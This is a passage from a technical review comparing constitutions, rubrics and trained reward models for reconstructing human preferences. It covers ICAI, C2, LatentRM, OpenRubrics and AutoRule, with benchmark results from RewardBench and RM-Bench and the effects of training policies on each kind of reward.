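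The result also depends on which model is the judge. With the same constitutions from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39% on the flipped labels, compared with 36% without rules. In a separate test of the constitution that had done best on the training pairs, GPT-4o scored 70%, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku both scored between 59% and 60%.

Groups of real people with different tastes give a less artificial test. PRISM is a dataset of conversations, many on controversial topics, with ratings from 1,396 people. Findeis and colleagues selected 30 pairs in which annotators born in one region had preferred Mistral-7b, a model that group tended to rank higher than other groups did. A constitution made from those pairs recovered 77% of the labels, compared with 58% for the judge without rules and 50% for a constitution made from another region's pairs. Because there were so few pairs,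 the researchers held none out for testing, so the 77% measures how well the rules summarize the data and doesn't predict how the rules would do on new pairs.

### A reward model fitted to the same few pairs

The reward model in the table is PairRM, a 400-million-parameter model already trained on a much larger set of ordinary preferences. Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same pairs that were used to produce the constitutions, holding out 10 of the 65 to choose the best version.

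The two methods effectively tied on ordinary labels, where PairRM scored 69.2% and the constitution 68.5%, a difference of about half a pair in a test set of 65. On flipped labels, the constitution did much better, scoring 66.4% to PairRM's 38.5%. Another table in the paper gives PairRM 46.6% in the same setting, which would still be well below the constitution's score. With 324 training pairs, PairRM rose to 50.0% and the constitution fell to 61.5%.

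The flipped test supports the prediction that rules do better when data are scarce, but it puts PairRM at a disadvantage. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, swapping every winner and loser only reverses the sign of the best-fitting scores, so a reward model with a new, untrained output layer should learn flipped labels about as easily as ordinary ones. PairRM had to unlearn its earlier training first, and 55 examples weren't enough. The judge didn't have this problem because it received the reversal as an instruction.

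Findeis and colleagues concede that "a custom-trained reward model with extensive data may surpass our method", though at a much higher cost and without readable rules. The gap between the two narrows from 65 to 324 pairs, which also suggests this, but two dataset sizes can't show whether the reward model would overtake their method, or at how many pairs.

A reward model can adapt to unusual preferences without written rules. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes one that reads labeled examples when it is used and adjusts its choices to match them. Given up to 64 examples with flipped labels, it followed the reversed preference with up to 89% accuracy on tests of safety and helpfulness. Those tests differ from AlpacaEval, so the 89% isn't comparable with the constitution's 66%. Still, the result shows that not every reward model that learns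 from raw comparisons fails as PairRM did.

### The same rules, combined in different ways

A constitution doesn't specify what to do when its rules conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much this matters in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. The study is partly a critique by one of ICAI's inventors, since Findeis is a coauthor. The paper separates three jobs. A *discoverer* proposes the rules, an *annotator* (here a language model rather than a person) decides which response each rule favors, and an *executor* combines those verdicts into a choice. In ICAI, the executor is a judge that reads the whole constitution, so how it combines the rules is hidden.

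Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They used six language models on each, which gave 18 setups, and selected 30 rules per setup. Then they kept the rules fixed and changed the combining step. The table shows average reconstruction accuracy on held-out pairs, including a column for a refined set of rules (ICAI+), explained in the next part of this section.

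| Combining step | ICAI rules | ICAI+ rules |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall reading | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the rules | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate applicable rule decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With ICAI's rules, the judge and the majority vote chose the same response only 73.4% of the time. Each pair has only two responses, so when the judge and the vote disagree, exactly one of them matches the label. The averages therefore imply that in 1,000 held-out pairs they disagree on 266, with the judge right on 152 of those and the vote right on 114. The judge's extra accuracy comes from overriding the vote on these pairs for reasons that aren't in the constitution.

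Some of those overrides probably correct for bad rules. Clifford and colleagues chose the 30 rules to maximize the accuracy of the majority vote on the training pairs, where it reached 69.5%. On new pairs, the vote's accuracy fell by almost nine points, while the judge's fell by only two. In one AlpacaEval setup, half of the rules applied to 0.4% of the training pairs or fewer, about two out of 520. The average rule in that setup was right 88% of the time on the training pairs it covered and 59% of the time on new ones. A majority vote gives a rule that fit the training pairs by chance a full vote wherever it applies, whereas a judge can ignore it. But the study has no results for a judge without a constitution, so it doesn't show how much of the 64.5% comes from the rules.

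Decision trees did worst, although they are readable and can represent any way of combining verdicts. Clifford and colleagues prove that trees are very inefficient at counting votes. For an odd number $d$ of yes/no votes, a tree that always reproduces the majority needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves (end points). This is because a leaf can safely answer "yes" only if its path has already found $(d+1)/2$ yes votes. That leaves $(d-1)/2$ votes open, so the leaf covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ of the $2^{d-1}$ combinations with a yes majority. With 29 rules, the tree needs at least 16,384 leaves, but the largest training sets had only 800 pairs. A small tree can use only a few rules on each path, so it ignores the weak evidence from the rest.

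The boosted trees add up many small trees and can learn weights and interactions, but they only matched the majority vote. On PRISM with rules from DeepSeek v3.1, they correctly predicted 80.4% of the training labels and 64.5% of the new ones. A more complex formula for combining the verdicts doesn't seem to recover much that a simple count misses, at least with a few hundred training pairs. More of the lost accuracy probably comes from the rules and the verdicts on them.

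### The same rule, read by different models

Clifford and colleagues tested the verdicts separately by giving the same rules to all six models. When two models both considered a rule relevant, they agreed on which response it favored 72.2% of the time. The 73% in the abstract is the figure for the refined rules in the detailed results. When a model judged the same rules again, it matched its earlier verdicts 80.5% of the time, even at the setting that makes output most repeatable. One source of the noise may be the prompt's instruction to pick a side when uncertain.

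Agreement varied widely from one pair of models to another. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9% of verdicts, almost as often as a model agrees with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with each of the others only 65% to 67% of the time. These pairwise figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that a developer could swap one strong judge for another without changing the reward much, while switching to a small, cheap judge would change it considerably.

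Different models also generate different rules. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini recovered 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out labels, respectively. DeepSeek's list included "expresses understanding of the user's concern" and "provides more detailed meal descriptions", while GPT-4o-mini's included rules about inviting the user to say more and giving advice on cash flow. Since such different lists predict the labels about equally well, a list's accuracy does not show that its rules are the reasons for the annotators' choices.

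### Better rules, and richer reasons

Clifford and colleagues' ICAI+ tries to improve the rules before combining them. It tests each candidate on a sample of up to 100 training pairs and drops those that rarely apply or are barely better than chance. If a rule is only moderately accurate (usually between 55% and 65%), ICAI+ gives the discoverer examples of pairs the rule gets right and wrong, and the discoverer rewrites it. The discoverer is prompted to add conditions and exceptions, which the clinician-and-patient example needed. Many of the new rules contain an "unless", but it isn't always useful. For example, one rule already favors accurate and practical instructions, and its exception is to put accuracy first when correctness matters most.

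Averaged over the 18 setups, ICAI+ raised a rule's coverage of held-out pairs from about 17% to 50%, and its accuracy on those pairs from about 60% to 62%. The majority vote gained four points and nearly matched the judge's accuracy. The two now agreed on 78.4% of pairs. The judge alone was right on about 112 pairs in 1,000, compared with 104 for the vote alone. A developer with good rules can therefore use the majority vote, which anyone can check, and lose about one point of accuracy.

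The judge's average rose by only one point, and nearly all of that came from AlpacaEval (64.9% to 68.0%), which had only 128 test pairs. On Chatbot Arena it stayed at about 60.5%, and on PRISM it fell from 68.2% to 67.8%. Tripling the coverage of the rules therefore barely changed how well a judge could use them, perhaps because the judge was already supplying what the first set lacked. ICAI+ also had little effect on agreement between models, which agreed slightly more often on which response a rule favored (73.0%) and slightly less often on whether the rule applied at all.

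Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic ICAI* that one pass over a pair of responses misses most of the considerations behind a complex choice. In their method, a language model plays several personas who debate why one response won, and the competing explanations are used to write the rules. On MuCE-Pref and LiTBench, two datasets of preferences about creative work, the method predicted choices better on average than ICAI-style baselines and than prompting a model to deliberate. Language models acting as annotators also preferred the resulting constitutions.

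Creative writing is a sensible place to try this, since a good story can win a comparison for many reasons. But a label contains only one bit of information, and a debate can't add to what the annotator recorded. The extra reasons come from the language model's knowledge of why people like stories. They may improve predictions without being the annotator's reasons. If language models prefer the longer explanation, that is weak evidence that it is the right one.

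### How far 65% is from the best possible score

Annotators disagree with one another, so no method can recover every label. Neither Findeis and colleagues nor Clifford and colleagues report how often people agreed on their datasets, but the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers allows a rough estimate. Suppose that on every pair each annotator picks the more popular response with probability $p$. Two annotators then agree with probability

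$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.84$. A perfect predictor of the popular choice would match 84% of individual labels. But suppose instead that annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, and now the best possible score is also 73%. Every other mixture of easy and hard pairs falls between the two.

If the new datasets are about as noisy, a reconstruction accuracy of 64.5% is 14.5 points above chance, where the maximum possible gain is 23 to 34 points. The rules therefore recover roughly half of the predictable part of the labels, which is a fair amount for 30 short sentences but far from complete. AlpacaEval should have a higher limit, since a majority of four annotators is less noisy than one person, but judges without distilled rules don't do much better on it. Findeis and colleagues note that the top judge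 on AlpacaEval's own leaderboard agrees with people 71.0% of the time.

Henneking and Beger show that the score depends strongly on the data. As a control, they included an irrelevant constitution with rules such as preferring cats over dogs.

| Dataset | Irrelevant rules | ICAI rules | Best of their improved versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, built from five rules | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
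| UltraFeedback, clear gaps in quality | 47.0% | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 56.6% | 60.7% | 60.8% |

The rules reproduced the labels very well where the labels followed rules. On the harmlessness data, they beat rules about cats by only four points, and the improved versions did no better. Henneking and Beger say that people also struggle to guess those labels, because the two responses in a pair are often similar.

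A pairwise reward model fitted to the same pairs would help show how much of the rules' error comes from noisy labels and how much from information the rules lose. The further it scored above the rules' 65% average, the more they would have lost, and a score of 75% would mean they had lost a lot. For human labels, these studies provide that comparison only on AlpacaEval, with PairRM and at most 324 training pairs. Neither ICAI study reports a reward model's score on Chatbot Arena or PRISM, so the 65% average can't be compared with one directly.

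### Accurate copies of bad labels

A high score can also reflect a bias in the labels. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check a set of suspicious rules against about 13,000 human comparisons. A rule to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the labels in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, and it applied to about 97% of the pairs in each. Rules favoring wordy or redundant responses also appeared in three of the six constitutions generated from AlpacaEval's ordinary labels. Deleting such a rule could lower reconstruction accuracy but improve the reward. A reward model fitted to these labels could learn the same bias, with no written rule to reveal it.

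Findeis and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove annotators like padding. Longer answers often contain more information, which alone can make a rule about length match the labels. They also point out that the data can contain a bias even if no rule in the constitution reflects it, because the algorithm tends to miss patterns that affect few pairs.

Rules that match the labels may not improve a model's answers. Henneking and Beger put a ten-rule constitution derived from UltraFeedback into the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and gave it 100 instructions from the same dataset. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of the unprompted model 46.7% of the time, or 48.5% after an adjustment for the judge's bias toward longer answers. With a standard error of about five points, neither figure is distinguishable from the 50% expected if the rules had no effect. The test was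 small and only prompted a model that had already been through preference training, so it provides little evidence about using the rules as a reward.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares two constitutions by aligning a model to each. One came from ICAI and the other from a method that also draws on people's stated reasons and values. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the second constitution, but the two models had similar benchmark scores. In its answers, the model aligned to the second constitution put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

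## Reward-model benchmarks: accuracy on unfamiliar data

A reconstruction test takes its training and test pairs from the same dataset. But a reward used to train a policy has to score responses from a model that keeps changing, often on prompts unlike the ones annotators saw. Reward-model benchmarks come closer to those conditions, since their data usually comes from sources outside the reward's training data. Each prompt in a benchmark has a known best response, and the score is how often the reward ranks that response first.

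Several recent papers report that reward models that use rules beat those that don't on these benchmarks. In most of these papers, the better model also had other advantages, such as a newer base model, more reasoning before each verdict, or rules from a much larger model. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) removed most of these differences by training both kinds of model on the same 5,000 comparisons, so its experiment is the most informative.

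### What the benchmarks test

RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and good reward models now score above 90% on it. RewardBench 2, which includes factuality and instruction following, is harder because it offers four responses to each prompt, so random guessing scores 25%. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify which of two responses is factually and logically correct on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding tasks. Kawabata and Sugawara give credit on JudgeBench only if the judge picks the right response in both orders of presentation, so random guessing again scores about 25%.

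RM-Bench tests whether good style leads reward models to prefer the worse of two responses. It has about 4,000 pairs, and both responses in a pair come from the same model. In its hard subset, the worse response has the better style. In one pair that Liu and colleagues discuss, a user asks for an executive summary of a company. One response is a single complete sentence, while the other has headings and numbered lists but breaks off in the middle of a bullet point. A judge without rules picked the unfinished response and praised it as comprehensive.

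A reward model that has learned to score long, formatted answers higher can do worse than chance on the hard pairs. Liu and colleagues list five models that output a single score, with accuracies between 44.8% and 54.3% on this subset. The model with the best RewardBench score (95.1%) has the lowest accuracy on the hard pairs.

### The same comparisons, with and without rules

Kawabata and Sugawara took their 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rather than people scored the responses. They trained judges from two open 8-billion-parameter models. Tulu3-8B-SFT had been trained only to imitate good answers, while Qwen3-8B had already gone through several stages of training to develop reasoning.

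The baseline is a judge that reads both responses, writes an analysis and picks a winner. During training, GRPO rewards it for following the output format and for agreeing with the preference label. It therefore learns from raw comparisons, but unlike a plain Bradley–Terry scorer, it reasons before each verdict and can apply its own criteria. So the experiment measures what written rules add to a judge that already reasons.

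Each rubric in this experiment consists of an analysis of the question and a checklist of yes/no items. The model that writes it sees both responses but not the label. The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks, where guessing would score about 37.5%.

| Judge | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Trained on comparisons, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
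| Same judge, self-generated rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| Same judge, rubrics from a 32B model | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

Self-generated rubrics lowered the Tulu3 judge's accuracy by 2.2 points and raised the Qwen3 judge's by 0.9. Training on the comparisons did not improve Qwen3-8B, so its baseline is no better than the untrained model.

Rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, raised accuracy by 15.4 and 3.7 points. The rules probably don't account for all of these gains. The model writing the rubric is prompted to work out what an ideal answer needs before it writes the checklist, and the judge reads this analysis. On JudgeBench, where the judge has to know which answer is correct, the larger model's rubrics raised the Tulu3 judge's accuracy from 35.8% to 59.2%. Qwen3-8B scores 60.1% there without a rubric. The rubrics most likely pass on the larger model's knowledge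 of the answers.

Kawabata and Sugawara then looked at why self-generated rubrics help so little. Most of these rubrics barely changed the probability the judge gave to the right response. To find out whether the judge was ignoring the rubrics or the rubrics were poor, they generated five rubrics for each pair in RM-Bench's hard subset and had GPT-5 grade each one from 1 to 5. They kept 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (graded 4 or 5) and at least one bad one (graded 1 or 2).

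| Rubric | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Judges do follow rubrics, and a bad rubric lowers accuracy about as much as a good one raises it. But GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so a rubric could get a high grade because it pointed to the right response. The "good" row is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy a developer could expect on new pairs, whose labels are unknown.

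### Training the judge to reject bad rubrics

C2 (short for "cooperative yet critical") trains one model to write better rubrics and another to ignore bad ones, using only the original comparisons. For each comparison, the base model writes 16 rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara then measure how far each rubric $r$ moves the base model's own verdict. Let

$$m(r) = \log p(\text{preferred} \mid r) - \log p(\text{rejected} \mid r)$$

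and let $m_\varnothing$ be the same quantity without a rubric. A rubric is *helpful* if $m(r) > \max(0, m_\varnothing)$ and *misleading* if $m(r) < \min(0, m_\varnothing)$.

Suppose the model without a rubric gives the correct Response A in the antibiotics pair a probability of 0.60, so $m_\varnothing \approx 0.41$. A rubric about false beliefs that raises the probability to 0.85 is helpful. One about warmth that lowers it to 0.30 is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.52 is neither, because the model still favors the right response, but less confidently. Like the filters in other methods, this test treats the label as correct, so C2 learns to reject rubrics that conflict with the labels, even where the labels are wrong.

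DPO trains the rubric writer on pairs made up of the most helpful and most misleading rubric for each comparison. The judge trains with GRPO on tasks with and without rubrics. When it gets a rubric, it must label it helpful or misleading before naming a winner, and it earns reward for both answers. In use, the judge follows a rubric it has labeled helpful, and otherwise judges again without one. The baseline judge went through its smaller training set three times and C2's judge went through its larger one once, so the amount of training was similar.

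C2 beat the baseline by 3.3 points with Tulu3 and 3.8 with Qwen3. With Qwen3, it matched the baseline judge given rubrics from the 32B model, but with Tulu3 it was 12 points behind. Its biggest gain was on RM-Bench with Qwen3, where accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.8%. With Tulu3, accuracy on that benchmark rose only from 64.9% to 65.6%.

The ability to reject rubrics matters most when many of them are bad. When Kawabata and Sugawara cut the share of good rubrics on the 300 hard pairs from 90% to 10%, the Qwen3 baseline's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3, C2 was slightly less accurate than the baseline when nearly all the rubrics were good, apparently because it rejected some useful ones.

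The rubrics also improved. In a blind check of 80 rubrics from each Qwen3 writer, the share with no errors rose from 35% to 52.5%, and the share with only vague items such as "Is it accurate?" fell from 34% to 5%. But the share with requirements that were not in the prompt rose from 12.5% to 19%.

C2 generates about 2.4 times as much text per verdict as the baseline. To account for this, Kawabata and Sugawara gave the baseline 2.5 times as many attempts and took a majority vote. C2 still led by two to three points with Tulu3 and by about two with Qwen3. This test used only RewardBench, so it does not show how much of the larger gain on RM-Bench comes from extra computation.

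Better verdicts also led to better policies. Each judge ranked eight responses to each of 20,000 new UltraFeedback prompts, and the base model was trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard (style-controlled), which both use a language model to compare the policy's answers with a reference model's.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
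|---|---|---|
| Tulu3, before DPO | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Tulu3, baseline judge | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| Tulu3, C2 | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3, before DPO | 37.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3, baseline judge | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3, C2 | 40.9% | 74.6% |

C2 also did better than the baseline judge at picking the best of 16 answers from Qwen3-8B. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, accuracy was 47.5% with C2 and 44.4% with the baseline. On the logic test LogiQA, the difference was only 0.4 points. These results support training on rubrics of this kind, but a C2 rubric differs from a constitution because its writer sees the two responses being compared. Each rubric therefore applies to only one pair and can contain a hint about which response is better.

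### What a plain scorer loses outside its training data

In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) include a comparison that C2 lacks, with a model that only outputs a score. They trained several kinds of reward model, all starting from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on the same 43,201 prompts with ranked responses. The score-only model was trained with the Plackett–Luce loss, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Another model, the judge, wrote its own rubric, evaluated every response against it and gave each a mark out of ten. It was trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded for ranking the responses correctly.

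On held-out data of the same kind, the scorer got a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.673 and the judge got 0.588. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so, ignoring ties, the scorer ordered about 84% of pairs correctly and the judge about 79%. The ranking of the scorer and the judge changed on outside benchmarks, which included PPE Correctness, a set of prompts that mostly require difficult reasoning.

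| Reward model | Training distribution ($\tau$) | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scorer | 0.673 | 75.7% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Judge, before training | 0.497 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Judge, after training | 0.588 | 81.3% | 75.9% | 64.0% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 81.3% | 72.1% |

The scorer trailed the trained judge by 5.6 points on RM-Bench and by 14.3 on its hard subset. This fits the idea that a flexible model picks up superficial patterns in its training data. The gap appeared even though Lee and colleagues had tried to prevent such learning by discarding the 40% of examples that were easiest to predict from simple features of the text.

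But the scorer beat the trained judge on PPE Correctness, and an untrained judge beat both. Training taught the judge to resist misleading style on RM-Bench, but it seems to have made the judge somewhat less accurate on PPE.

The results by subject suggest that reasoning mattered more than rubrics. On RM-Bench's math pairs, the judge scored 90.9% and the scorer 71.1%. Math accounts for about 5 points of the judge's 5.6-point overall lead, since the two were within about three points of each other on chat, code and safety. The scorer did better on PPE's instruction-following pairs, 64.1% to 52.3%, even though rubrics ought to be most useful for checking explicit instructions.

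The judge could also write thousands of tokens and see all the responses together, while the scorer wrote nothing and saw one response at a time. Each result comes from a single training run. The rubrics are part of the judge's reasoning rather than rules distilled from a dataset.

LatentRM, Lee and colleagues' own method, combines the two. A generator writes a rubric and an evaluation $z$, and a scorer reads them with the prompt and responses $x$ before it assigns scores. Training maximizes

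$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)\big],$$

where $y$ is the correct ranking, $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters and $\varphi$ for the scorer's. The generator earns reward whenever its text leads the scorer to give the correct ranking a higher probability. LatentRM had the best overall result on every test in the table, so a developer doesn't have to choose between written criteria and a fitted score. In a short reinforcement-learning run, its policy won 58.5% of length-controlled comparisons against the plain scorer's policy, but only 51.5% against the trained judge's.

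### Learning rubrics from a larger model

Liu and colleagues' CDRRM gains more from rubrics than C2 does, but it uses a much larger teacher. The teacher, Qwen3-235B, lists the differences between the two responses in each pair and then writes a rubric. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer on 3,000 such examples, then tested its rubrics with an unmodified Qwen3-8B judge.

| Qwen3-8B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
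|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Teacher writes rubrics in one step | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Teacher contrasts responses first | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

RMB is another benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Both rubric writers learned from the same teacher, so the difference between the last two rows isn't due to the teacher's size. On RM-Bench, one-step rubrics added almost nothing, while the contrast step added 11 points. That step requires a close reading of both responses, and the trained writer is also given both, so these rubrics, like C2's, can already contain part of the judgment.

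Fine-tuning the judge on another 3,000 examples raised the average from 85.8% to 87.0%. Increasing the rubric writer's training data from 1,000 to 12,000 examples raised the average only from 85.6% to 86.0%. Liu and colleagues conclude that writing rubrics is easy to learn from little data. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-8B could already judge most of these pairs and only needed a prompt telling it what to look for.

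*OpenRubrics* uses a stricter setup at test time: its 8-billion-parameter rubric generator sees only the prompt. The rubric therefore can't reveal which response is better, and a developer can reuse it for any number of responses to that prompt. A second 8-billion-parameter model uses the rubric to judge the responses. Together, the two models averaged 70.1% on a set of reward-model and instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for an ordinary Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics. Since fine-tuning changed both the rubric writer and the judge, the 12.4-point gain reflects their combined effect.

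The other models in that test are reasoning judges built by other groups, with different data and mostly older base models, and none is a plain scorer. However, *OpenRubrics* did use plain scorers to make some of its training data. It had two existing reward models rank the responses to science and medical questions, then generated rubrics to explain those rankings. Some of its rules are therefore a compressed version of what scorers had already learned from raw comparisons.

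In a side comparison, the paper tests a commercial model that judges directly against one that uses rubrics from a second commercial model. With rubrics, accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on RewardBench 2's test of precise instructions but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs. Rubrics help when the prompt contains requirements that the judge might overlook, but they can reduce accuracy when the better answer is just better overall.

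### Rules from seventy comparisons

In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that they distilled one fixed set of rules from 70 comparisons and gave it to a Qwen3-8B judge, which then scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scorer built from the same base model and trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%.

Their method has a language model write a rubric for one comparison, check that the rubric recovers the label, and revise it up to ten times if it does not. The next step chooses a small, varied set from all the rubrics. It turns each rule into a vector, as ICAI does, and adds rules one at a time to increase the *coding rate*,

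$$\mathcal{C} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^\top E\Big),$$

where the columns of $E$ are the vectors, $|R|$ is the number of rules and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, here 0.5. With one rule of length 1, the rate is about 0.80. An exact duplicate leaves it at 0.80, while an unrelated rule raises it to 1.10. The procedure stopped after 70 pairs because new rules had become too similar to the old ones. It left about 60 rules, which a final step arranged under five headings.

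This selection step favors variety and ignores how many comparisons a rule covers, so it could keep a rare safety rule that ICAI's filter would drop. The variety doesn't seem to matter much for accuracy on these benchmarks, because Xie and colleagues also ran ICAI and got nearly the same result.

| Reward | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rules | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, five raw comparisons in the prompt | 79.3% |
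| Qwen3-8B, ICAI rules | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, rules from 70 comparisons | 84.6% |
| Scorer from Qwen3-8B, 26 million comparisons | 82.0% |
| Best scorer (from Llama 3.1 8B) | 90.9% |

Without any rules, Qwen3-8B was already about as accurate as the scorer trained on 26 million comparisons. Rules distilled from 70 comparisons added 2.8 points, mostly on RewardBench 2. Qwen3-8B had nearly all of its ability before it received the rules, so the result doesn't show that 70 comparisons contain as much information as 26 million. The best scorer in the study beat Qwen3-8B with the rules by more than six points, and it also beat a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with the same rules (88.9%).

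In the row with five raw comparisons, the same judge received examples instead of rules, and its accuracy fell. Five examples are far fewer than 70, and putting examples in a prompt is different from training on them. Still, a judge with fixed weights seems to make better use of a written rule than of the comparisons the rule came from.

Rules from human preferences averaged 84.6%, and rules from UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores averaged 84.4%. Xie and colleagues take this similarity as evidence of robustness. It may also mean that the rules mostly restate general standards, such as accuracy and clarity, that the judge would have learned from almost any source.

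*OpenRubrics* and Xie and colleagues both used their judges to train Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. On Arena-Hard with style control, their policies scored 53.1% and 57.0%, compared with 50.3% for a policy trained with an older Skywork scorer. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, all three policies scored within a point of one another. The Skywork results come from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, so the three policies weren't trained in one controlled experiment.

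### How much of the gain comes from the rules

The studies differ in what they hold constant.

| Study | Main rival without rules | Same data | Same base model | Same inference compute | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kawabata and Sugawara | Judge that reasons | Yes | Yes | Only in one RewardBench test | The 8B model itself, or a 32B model |
| Lee and colleagues | Plain scorer | Yes | Yes | No | The 4B judge, while reasoning |
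| Liu and colleagues | Off-the-shelf scorers and judges | No | No | No | An 8B model that learned from a 235B model |
| *OpenRubrics* | Off-the-shelf reasoning judges | No | No | No | A fine-tuned 8B model, from the prompt alone |
| Xie and colleagues | Off-the-shelf scorers | No | For one rival | No | A language model, in advance |

Three of the studies also report how Qwen3-8B does without rules on the same two benchmarks. These figures should roughly agree, but they don't.

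| Study | RewardBench, no rules | RewardBench, with rules | RM-Bench, no rules | RM-Bench, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 79.7% | 90.4% | 74.7% | 86.1% |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | 89.1% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 87.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | 92.9% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% |

In Kawabata and Sugawara's row, the judge with rules is C2's and has had extra training. On RM-Bench, the scores with rules are within about two points of each other, while the scores without rules are 12 points apart. Rules add 11.4 points in the study whose judge scored lowest without them and 1.4 points in the study whose judge scored highest. Liu and colleagues' judge with rules does slightly worse than Xie and colleagues' judge without them. A different prompt or a longer chain of reasoning can apparently provide much of the improvement that rules do, and the size of a reported gain depends heavily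 on how well the researchers set up the judge without rules.

C2's ablations isolate the effect of the rules better than these totals do. In one, C2's trained writer supplied rubrics to the unchanged baseline judge. Average accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 rose from 61.4% for the baseline judge alone to 62.7% with Tulu3, and from 79.6% to 81.2% with Qwen3. Better rules from a writer no larger than the judge therefore added about 1.5 points. Retraining the judge added about two more. Some of that second gain may come from better judging in general, since none of the ablations runs the retrained judge without a rubric.

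The size of the model that writes the rubrics can matter far more. With the judge and the rubric format fixed, replacing self-generated rubrics with the 32B model's raised Tulu3's score by 17.6 points and Qwen3's by 2.8, so a more knowledgeable rubric writer helped the weaker judge, Tulu3, much more. Extra computation can also help about as much as better rules. In *OpenRubrics*, taking a majority vote of five judgments instead of one raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's average from 70.1% to 73.0%.

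## Training experiments: which reward produces better models

A reward's accuracy on benchmarks poorly predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, a checklist reward correctly ranked 71.4% of RewardBench's safety pairs and 88.5% of its reasoning pairs, while the Skywork reward model correctly ranked 93.0% and 98.1%. But a policy trained on the checklists followed detailed instructions better than one trained on Skywork. Researchers therefore have to train policies on both kinds of reward to learn which works better.

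### Rules that supplement a reward model

*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) distilled rules from 256 comparisons, drawn at random from UltraFeedback, and used the rules in reinforcement learning. Wang and Xiong asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to justify the winning response in each comparison. R1 then turned each chain of reasoning into explicit rules and merged the rules from all the pairs, which typically leaves only 1–2% of them. The remaining rules include being concise and sticking to the question, and asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Unlike ICAI, AutoRule does not filter rules by testing them against the labels.

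During training, a small judge (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) decides whether a response satisfies each rule. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the response satisfies rule $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $K$ rules, the total reward is

$$R(x,y) = \underbrace{\frac{10}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i - 7.5}_{\text{rules}} + \underbrace{r_\theta(x,y)}_{\text{reward model}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $r_\theta$ is a pairwise reward model fitted to comparisons from a filtered set of about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples. A response that satisfies every rule gets 2.5 points from the rules, one that satisfies three quarters of them gets 0, and one that satisfies none gets −7.5. Wang and Xiong chose the two constants to put the rule score on about the same scale as the reward model's.

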